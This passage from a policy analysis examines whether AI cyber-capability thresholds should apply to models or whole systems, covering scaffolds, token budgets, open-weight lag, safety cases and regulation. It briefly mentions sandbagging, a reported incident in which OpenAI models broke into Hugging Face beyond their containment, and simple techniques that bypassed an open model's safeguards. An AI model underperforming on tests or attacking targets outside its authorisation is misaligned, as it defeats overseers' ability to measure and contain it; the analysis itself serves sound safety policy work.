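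In the trends report, AISI adds that it may underestimate the most a model can do, particularly when someone is trying hard to misuse it. AISI often can't fine-tune the models it tests, doesn't use as much computing as possible, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the task. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold and describe the capability they measured with it as a lower bound.

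The Frontier Model Forum complains that developers lack standard elicitation methods. In terms of the formula, each developer searches a different part of S with a different b, so two companies may report 35% for quite different models. The Forum also says that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that it is unclear which combination of evidence would.

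Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability. The EU's stricter code of practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of likely attackers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Developers will find it difficult to match attackers' resources in testing when nobody knows what those resources are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to scale up its elicitation effort to match the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers gave the developer 75% on this point, partly because it doesn't specify what resources it assumes those attackers have.

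### Scaffolds that appear after release

Even a perfect search of today's scaffolds could miss what a model will be able to do with next year's. AISI's best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test of ordinary software engineering. Outsiders' best scaffolds reliably beat a minimal scaffold around the strongest model of the time, and in late 2024 they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. AISI found that even the newest models in a minimal scaffold had historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. A year of scaffold work could therefore improve performance as much as a new generation of models.

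The difference has narrowed since then. Newer models may need less help from a scaffold, which would make premise 3 less important over time. But AISI says the test may also have become too easy, or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the latest models.

The weights can change too. The later version of Mythos Preview took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first version. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one has therefore not measured the model it released.

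### Attackers who spend more than testers

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an increase that could be enough to cross a threshold.

In that illustration, the model gains about 5.4 points each time the number of tokens doubles. If the trend continued, the model would reach 50% at around 660 million tokens. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so at the same prices a 660-million-token attempt might cost between $130 and $800. That would be expensive for a tester with hundreds of tasks to run, but a criminal group with one valuable target could easily afford it.

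No one has shown that the trend continues that far for any particular model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on simulated networks, found no plateau as budgets rose. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version of Mythos Preview levelled off on "The Last Ones" at an average that was high but short of full completion.

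Attackers may also gain more from extra spending than some defenders do. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench's hacking exercises rose steadily with spending, while on a test of investigating attacks, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls.

### Systems with several models, or none

The formula covers only one model, but an attacker can use several. Suppose two companies each have a model that scores 35% against a threshold of 50% (these numbers are also invented). A scaffold gives every task to both models and keeps whichever answer works. If their failures are independent, the system succeeds on 1 − 0.65 × 0.65, or about 58% of tasks. If both models solve exactly the same tasks, the system stays at 35%, and if they solve none of the same tasks, it reaches 70%. Neither company could tell from its own tests which of these is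 true. RoboDuck already combined three models in roughly this way.

Supporters of the definition could let S include other companies' models, along with fuzzers and solvers, but then every model gets a high score. A scaffold could ignore m and send all the work to the strongest model available, so the weakest chatbot would have the same C(m) as Astra. Mayhem's performance without any language model would also become a minimum score for every model ever released. To avoid this, the developer has to subtract what people could do anyway:

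```
ability added by m = C(m) − best performance of any system without m
```

Meta's question about what frontier AI would "uniquely enable" is close to this. It works well for a model that is far ahead of the rest, but badly for models that can replace each other. Suppose the best system scores 20% without either of two similar open-weight models, and 55% with either one. Once both are public, removing one leaves the score at 55%, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no ability, even though the two models together added 35 points.

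Developers can give a model conventional tools such as fuzzers and solvers during a test, and OpenAI gave Astra common research tools. But a general coding scaffold doesn't include a tuned system like Atlantis, and a test without such a system can't measure what the model would add to it. Testing new models inside one of the finalists' published systems would improve the tests.

### Ways to narrow the gap

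Margins work best when developers set them separately for each ability. Better scaffolds have so far done little to help models build full exploits against hardened targets, so a modest margin might be enough for a threshold on that ability, provided it also allows for larger budgets. Finding flaws has depended much more on the scaffold, so it would need a wider margin. Developers would also need to publish the figures, which OpenAI hasn't done, so that outsiders could check whether the margins are wide enough.

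Scheduled re-testing would let developers use smaller margins, because each margin would have to cover only the scaffold improvements made before the next test. If those improvements added a steady 10 points a year, a developer would need a 10-point margin if it re-tested annually but only a 5-point margin if it re-tested every six months.

The computing for this can be affordable. At about $10 per attempt, running AISI's 71 tasks five times each would cost around $3,550 per model, although Mythos Preview cost about 20 times as much per attempt on ExploitBench. Expert time is probably the larger expense, because experts would need to update the scaffold. Rerunning an old test in an old scaffold would not show what a model can do in a better one.

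Re-testing also helps only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that hosts its model can restrict access the same day, but one that has released the weights can't recall them. The safety margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover every scaffold people might build for as long as they use the model.

Specialist outside teams can search parts of S that the developer overlooks. Irregular already reports results from whichever scaffold worked best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, and guidance from the international evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) are meant to make this work more systematic. But outside teams need the right access. For example, they need to be able to fine-tune a model to measure what an attacker with stolen weights could do.

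A developer can also compare a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes this as a common method, in which the developer infers that the new model is also safe if it scores consistently lower than the older one. The method is attractive partly because outsiders may already have spent a year building scaffolds for the older model, which is a more thorough search for effective scaffolds than any company could run.

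The comparison holds only if the two models would rank in the same order in a different scaffold, and they may not. On ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 at the middle stage until the scaffold began reminding models to continue. Gemini then fell behind, though partly because of technical failures.

Forecasting is the least developed remedy. Performance improves fairly regularly with more compute, so a developer could test a model at 12, 25 and 50 million tokens and extrapolate to larger budgets. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. However, newer models make better use of large budgets, so a trend fitted to older models would underestimate what newer ones can do.

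Testers can increase a token budget in steps because it is a single number, but there seems to be no comparable method for scaffolds, since a better scaffold depends on someone having a new idea. Developers could at least record how much each model gained from scaffolds in the year after its release, and use the largest of those gains as the margin for the next model. That margin would be crude, but it would replace an unstated guess with a number that outsiders could dispute.

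### What a safety case would have to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) drafts one for the risk of hacking, based on the claim that a model cannot cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

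To support that claim, the developer first identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, such as by enabling a non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a junior professional could. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real activity and measures how people of different skill levels do on them. Finally, it shows that the model doesn't lift the weaker group to the stronger group's level, and that the test brought out the model's full ability.

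Premise 3 is an objection to that last step. Goemans and colleagues say that how much elicitation is required depends on the attacker. A case about novices may need only modest elicitation, while one about sophisticated groups needs the best available scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. Testers should keep improving the system until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain. They should also look for evidence of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

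Even then, the developer has shown only that C(m) is low today. One objection that Goemans and colleagues say a case must answer is that testers can't see all the scaffolds in use, because some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. Their answer is a conservative threshold, which serves the same purpose as a margin. They don't explain how to set that threshold, which is the hardest part of the problem.

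For new kinds of attack, the template also requires the developer to monitor use of the model, revise the case when circumstances change, and have a way to take the model offline quickly. The same measures would help with new scaffolds. But Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that monitoring may not catch harm from open models in time. A case for an open-weight model therefore has to rely much more on foresight.

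OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks the dangerous ability, because it has concluded that Astra has it. Its case for Astra has to rest on the safeguards instead. An inability argument still matters for GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rates below Critical. To meet the template's standard, OpenAI would need to repeat Astra's long laboratory attempts with GPT-6 Sol, or explain why they would fail. GPT-6 Sol's low score on the newer V8 flaws is a good start on such an explanation. The score would be more convincing if outside specialists had spent a few weeks trying to raise it.

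## Whether thresholds on whole systems could work

Step 4 of the argument is that thresholds should apply to whole systems because model thresholds have a gap. Even if the gap is real, this remedy could fail. Thresholds on systems might miss just as much, or give duties to people who can't carry them out.

The cyber reasoning systems published after the AI Cyber Challenge are a hard case. Suppose someone downloads one in late 2026, changes the model setting, and runs it with a far stronger model than the original team had. Nobody has trained a new model or written a new scaffold for this, yet the combination can do more than the 2025 system. The competition systems only look for crashes, so the swap would mainly improve discovery and repair. But the strongest recent models can also develop exploits, so suppose the combination crosses OpenAI's High threshold.

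Under a threshold on models, the swap creates no new obligations. If the new model's developer had already rated it High, the safeguards should be in place. If not, nobody has to do anything. Under a threshold on systems, changing the setting creates a new system, and whoever changed it is the builder. That could be a student, a bank's security team or a criminal, none of whom is likely to have a frontier safety policy.

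### The case for rating systems

A model can do harm only as part of a system, so it seems natural to rate the system. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which sells automated security testing, called a model "a brain without a body", according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 found that the models worked best alongside experienced researchers. An executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers would not have the same learning curve, because they already know how attacks work. A rating for the model alone can't reflect that difference between users.

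Supporters can also argue that the builder knows the system best. A Microsoft security system that runs on several models at once found 16 new flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and log-ins. Microsoft can test what the combination can do, while a company that supplied one of the models could only guess. The same Axios report quotes AISI as saying that large jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases", because more computing can be enough. A threshold on systems would cover those jumps, at least in principle, because the computing budget is part of the system.

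The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was carried out by a system with more than one model. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model worked together, using at least three previously unknown flaws. OpenAI clearly had to respond because it ran both models. If the models had come from two companies, it would have been unclear who had to respond.

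However, Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone, given their benchmark results and what experts had said about them. If that's right, ordinary model tests had already given enough warning, and rating the system separately would have added little. The failure had more to do with what the models chose to attack and how well OpenAI had contained them.

### Too many systems to rate

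The most practical objection is that there are too many systems, and they change too quickly. If all seven finalists' systems ran in one framework, as OSS-CRS is meant to allow, they could be run alone or together in 127 combinations. A choice of ten models and three budgets for each combination would make 3,810 systems without any new code.

New systems can also take less time to build than to assess. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to help open-source maintainers. The engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a complete fuzzing setup, covering dozens of entry points into a program, in less than a day. They estimated that this would normally take at least several weeks. AISI's researchers, by comparison, spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a single model. If every substantial new system needed an assessment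 that thorough, most systems would be out of date before their assessments ended.

Supporters could reply that a threshold could cover only some systems, for example those that are sold or those that run on a large budget. That would make the number of systems manageable, but it would leave out a criminal group's private system, which is among those people worry about most. Exempting small changes wouldn't help much either, because replacing the model is a large change, and every user of a published system has a reason to do it whenever a better model comes out.

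### Systems built for defence

Most of the systems that would fall under a whole-system threshold belong to defenders. DARPA's finalists built their systems to repair software, and Trail of Bits' engineers check every finding by hand before it reaches a maintainer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the ability to identify a flaw is the same whether someone then patches it or exploits it. A threshold based on finding flaws would therefore apply mostly to people trying to fix them, since they are the ones who would report their systems.

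China has proposed a rule of roughly this kind, which would control tools according to what they do. Its draft export controls, published in October 2026, would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A published cyber reasoning system would probably count as a discovery tool whichever model it used. That would make the rule simple to apply, but it would also restrict a tool that defenders need.

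The difference between the ban and the restriction is sensible, though. Software that generates malware has few defensive uses, so a strict rule on such systems would hinder defenders little. A strict rule on discovery systems would hinder them more. Discovery is also where the evidence is strongest that capability lies in the surrounding system, so thresholds on systems would harm defence most where premise 2 gives the most reason to want them.

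Supporters can fairly answer that crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, not a ban. A large security company could keep logs, vet its staff and isolate its test machines without much trouble, but a volunteer who maintains a compression library probably couldn't, and might stop using the tool.

### The model as the scarce part

A developer can't test every system that other people build with its model. A threshold on whole systems makes those people responsible instead, which works if they are honest. An attacker won't report a system that has crossed the threshold, so any rule meant to stop attackers has to restrict something they need that someone else controls.

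The main argument for keeping thresholds on models is that only a few companies can train a frontier model, while scaffolds are cheap and many are already public. Exploit development against hardened software has also depended mostly on the model so far. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the European Commission similarly concentrates on the most advanced model providers because so many other AI systems depend on them.

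The developer of a hosted model also keeps control of it after release. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it and for what. If the newly swapped model runs on its developer's servers, every request from the cyber reasoning system passes through them. The developer can therefore cut off access the same day, which neither the team that published the system nor a regulator unaware of the system can do.

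This argument depends on the model staying scarce, and open-weight models put a limit on how long it does.

### How long the model stays scarce

Lee and Barry (2026) estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. Their estimate, which Epoch AI published on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index that combines many tests. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

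In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag behind closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It compared each open model with closed models that performed about as well. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks, though UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. This estimate and the October one use different methods and models, so they don't show that the lag grew between those months. Both suggest that a closed model's advantage lasts about half a year.

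For exploit development, the lag may be shorter. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

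Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has since reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes the code of such fixes before the updated browser reaches users. The fixes revealed where the flaws were, so the result is evidence about developing exploits for flaws rather than finding them.

Open models seem to be further behind on long attacks. In a joint British and American test published by NIST, the US standards agency, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of 32 on a simulated network called "The Last Ones", while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5.

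A lead of half a year still helps defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, as the Firefox result shows. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps of spring 2026. If the lag that Lee and Barry measured also applied to Astra, which OpenAI announced in September, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in March or April 2027.

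It is less clear how much harm has followed so far. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered the public evidence of serious attacks using GLM-5.3 thin more than a month after its release. A month is a short time, though, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was in August, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

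Open weights also remove most of the safeguards that crossing a threshold would trigger. Z.ai first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, but it published the weights after two weeks of testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's remaining safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that critics say safeguards are harder to enforce once other people can alter a model or combine it with outside tools. Anyone who swaps an open-weight model into a published system is combining it with outside tools.

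So the scarcity argument holds for closed models, but only for a limited time. However, this gives little support to step 4. If someone runs an open-weight model inside a published system on their own machines, neither the model's developer nor anyone who might enforce a threshold on systems can see it.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also leave an ability out of an open-weight model before releasing it. Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data from its training while keeping general coding skills. The company said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

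Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. A similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81.0% and so failed twice as many. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with far more training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of what it learned about software in general was probably useful for hacking too.

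The cuts did achieve what Moonshot said it wanted. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro ended up just below a model that people could already get. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash. Moonshot was in effect applying a threshold to the model, set at the level of the best available model. Such a threshold rises whenever another company releases a stronger model, so it can slow the spread of hacking ability but can't stop it.

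Moonshot's cuts may matter least inside a cyber reasoning system. The models in the AI Cyber Challenge mostly did ordinary programming jobs, and Moonshot deliberately left its model's programming ability intact. A fuzzer could supply some of what the model had lost. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed. Moonshot or an outside group could measure how much the cuts achieve in practice by running both versions of the model in one of the published systems and comparing the flaws each version finds.

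### What the rules attach to

The table shows how several existing and proposed rules would probably treat the swap.

| Rule | What it attaches to | Who must act when someone swaps the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The new model's provider, if it could reasonably have foreseen the combination |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | AI systems, mainly by intended use | Probably nobody |
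| California's SB 53 | Frontier models and their developers | Nobody at the time of the swap; the new model's developer had duties when it deployed the model |
| US federal proposals | Frontier models and their developers | The new model's developer, mainly before release |
| China's draft export controls | Tools, by function | Anyone exporting the tool, before or after the swap |
| A threshold on whole systems | The combination | Whoever changed the setting |

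The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems. Its strictest duties for systems apply mainly to listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and finding software flaws isn't one of them. The duties for models apply whatever people later do with the model. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which helps providers comply with the Act, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems".

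Under the same passage, however, those providers should also consider the system around the model. This includes, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, the other software that people may integrate the model into, and the computing power available when it runs. The European Commission had already warned in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that even a model below the state of the art could pose a systemic risk through "scaffolding". The EU has therefore put the duty on the model's provider but made the whole system part of the assessment.

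This works fairly well for the swap. The published systems are well known and OSS-CRS makes the swap easy, so a provider could hardly call the combination unforeseeable. That claim would be much more credible if someone invented a new kind of scaffold a year later. Providers must also give companies that build on their models the information they need, as Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains, but that helps only builders who want to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information or access and to order a model's recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would do little about weights people have already downloaded.

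California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Putting a model into a scaffold involves no training, so it adds nothing to this count. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A better scaffold built by someone else is neither a new model nor a modified version of one, so it does not require a new report.

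The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute". This implies that harm from a combination can count when the model did contribute materially. A material contribution is hard to establish in most systems, but the swap provides a good test. If the same software failed with the old model and succeeded with the new one, the new model clearly contributed. The model's contribution would be much harder to judge in a system like BugBuster, which relied mainly on conventional tools.

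The definition also counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack in which an expert steers a cyber reasoning system towards a target would seem to fall outside it. Even when a developer finds a risk that the definition covers, the law doesn't require the developer to reduce it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

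Members of the US Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by early December 2026, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could matter if a swapped model attacked a target its user had not intended. But none of the three is law, and all mainly concern models and their developers.

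### Regulating companies instead

Lawmakers could avoid the choice between models and systems by regulating companies. A company outlasts its models and scaffolds, and a duty to secure its weights or supervise its own experiments applies to every combination of them it runs. A rule for companies would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without anyone deciding which model had crossed a threshold.

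SB 53 already does some of this. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law's heaviest duties fall on developers that trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Revenue is easy to check but measures danger poorly. A small security company with cheap models and a very good scaffold could find more software flaws than a large company whose chatbot is used mostly for writing emails.

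Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, raises the main objection to relying on companies. It argues that existing rules already focus too much on what a single developer does with its own technology. Capabilities also spread through published research, open weights and distillation, where one company trains its model on the output of another's. In the swap, a rule for companies would cover the new model's developer if that developer were large enough and within the regulator's jurisdiction, but it probably wouldn't cover the person who made the swap.

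Americans for Responsible Innovation would add independent review before release, based on a safety case from the developer. The reviewer could ask for results from the strongest published systems, which would push developers to test their models in scaffolds other than their own. The duty to test would stay with the developer, which can delay the release.

### Restricting who can use the model

AI companies already use some measures that control parts of the system without rating the whole. One is to give a dangerous model only to users they have vetted. Anthropic did this through Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which includes *Patch the Planet*. Both companies require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models.

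In these programmes the model has crossed a threshold, but the company bases access decisions on more of the system, including who will operate it and for what purpose. *Patch the Planet* also covers how people handle the results. In the first round, Trail of Bits worked on 19 open-source projects, and its engineers reproduced the evidence for each flaw, removed duplicates and checked its severity before telling the maintainers.

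Vetted access solves the problem of scaffolds that appear after a model's release. A stranger can still write a better scaffold, but can't run it with the restricted model. The person in the hard case would have to apply for access, and the company could ask which software they planned to use. However, defenders who haven't been approved can't use the model either. Z.ai raised this objection when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

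Customer checks don't apply to a developer's own experiments. OpenAI's staff, for example, didn't need to pass one before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The checks are also voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview responsible but warns that little would compel the next developer to do the same.

### Monitoring use and reviewing agent products

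Monitoring can catch systems that no one thought to test. A developer that watches requests to its model doesn't need to predict what scaffold an attacker will build, because it can respond to what the attacker's system does. If the swapped system started writing exploits for a bank's software, the developer of a hosted model might notice and block the account.

But a developer sees only the part of the work that goes through its model. Most of BugBuster's activity, for example, would have been invisible to the companies that supplied its models. They would often have seen requests for scripts that generate valid input files, which look like ordinary programming. If a system divided its work between two companies' models, each company would also see only part of that work. Monitoring should therefore work better against exploit development, where the model does more of the work and the purpose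 of the requests is easier to recognise.

Reviewing a developer's own agent products separately closes a different gap, which arises when a company copies a model's rating to an agent built on it. OpenAI copied Astra's rating to dots, which was harmless only because Astra already had the highest rating.

The objections to thresholds on systems are much weaker for a company's own agent products. The company has only a few, knows exactly what is in them, and can test them before release and withdraw them if they prove too dangerous. The same is true of other large companies that sell or run such systems, including those that combine several suppliers' models, such as Microsoft. A threshold on systems could work for these companies, and it would cover combinations that no single model's developer can assess.

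A threshold on whole systems wouldn't stop someone from privately running a published system with an open-weight model, and neither would vetted access or monitoring. The developer that decides whether to release the model's weights is the last party able to prevent this.
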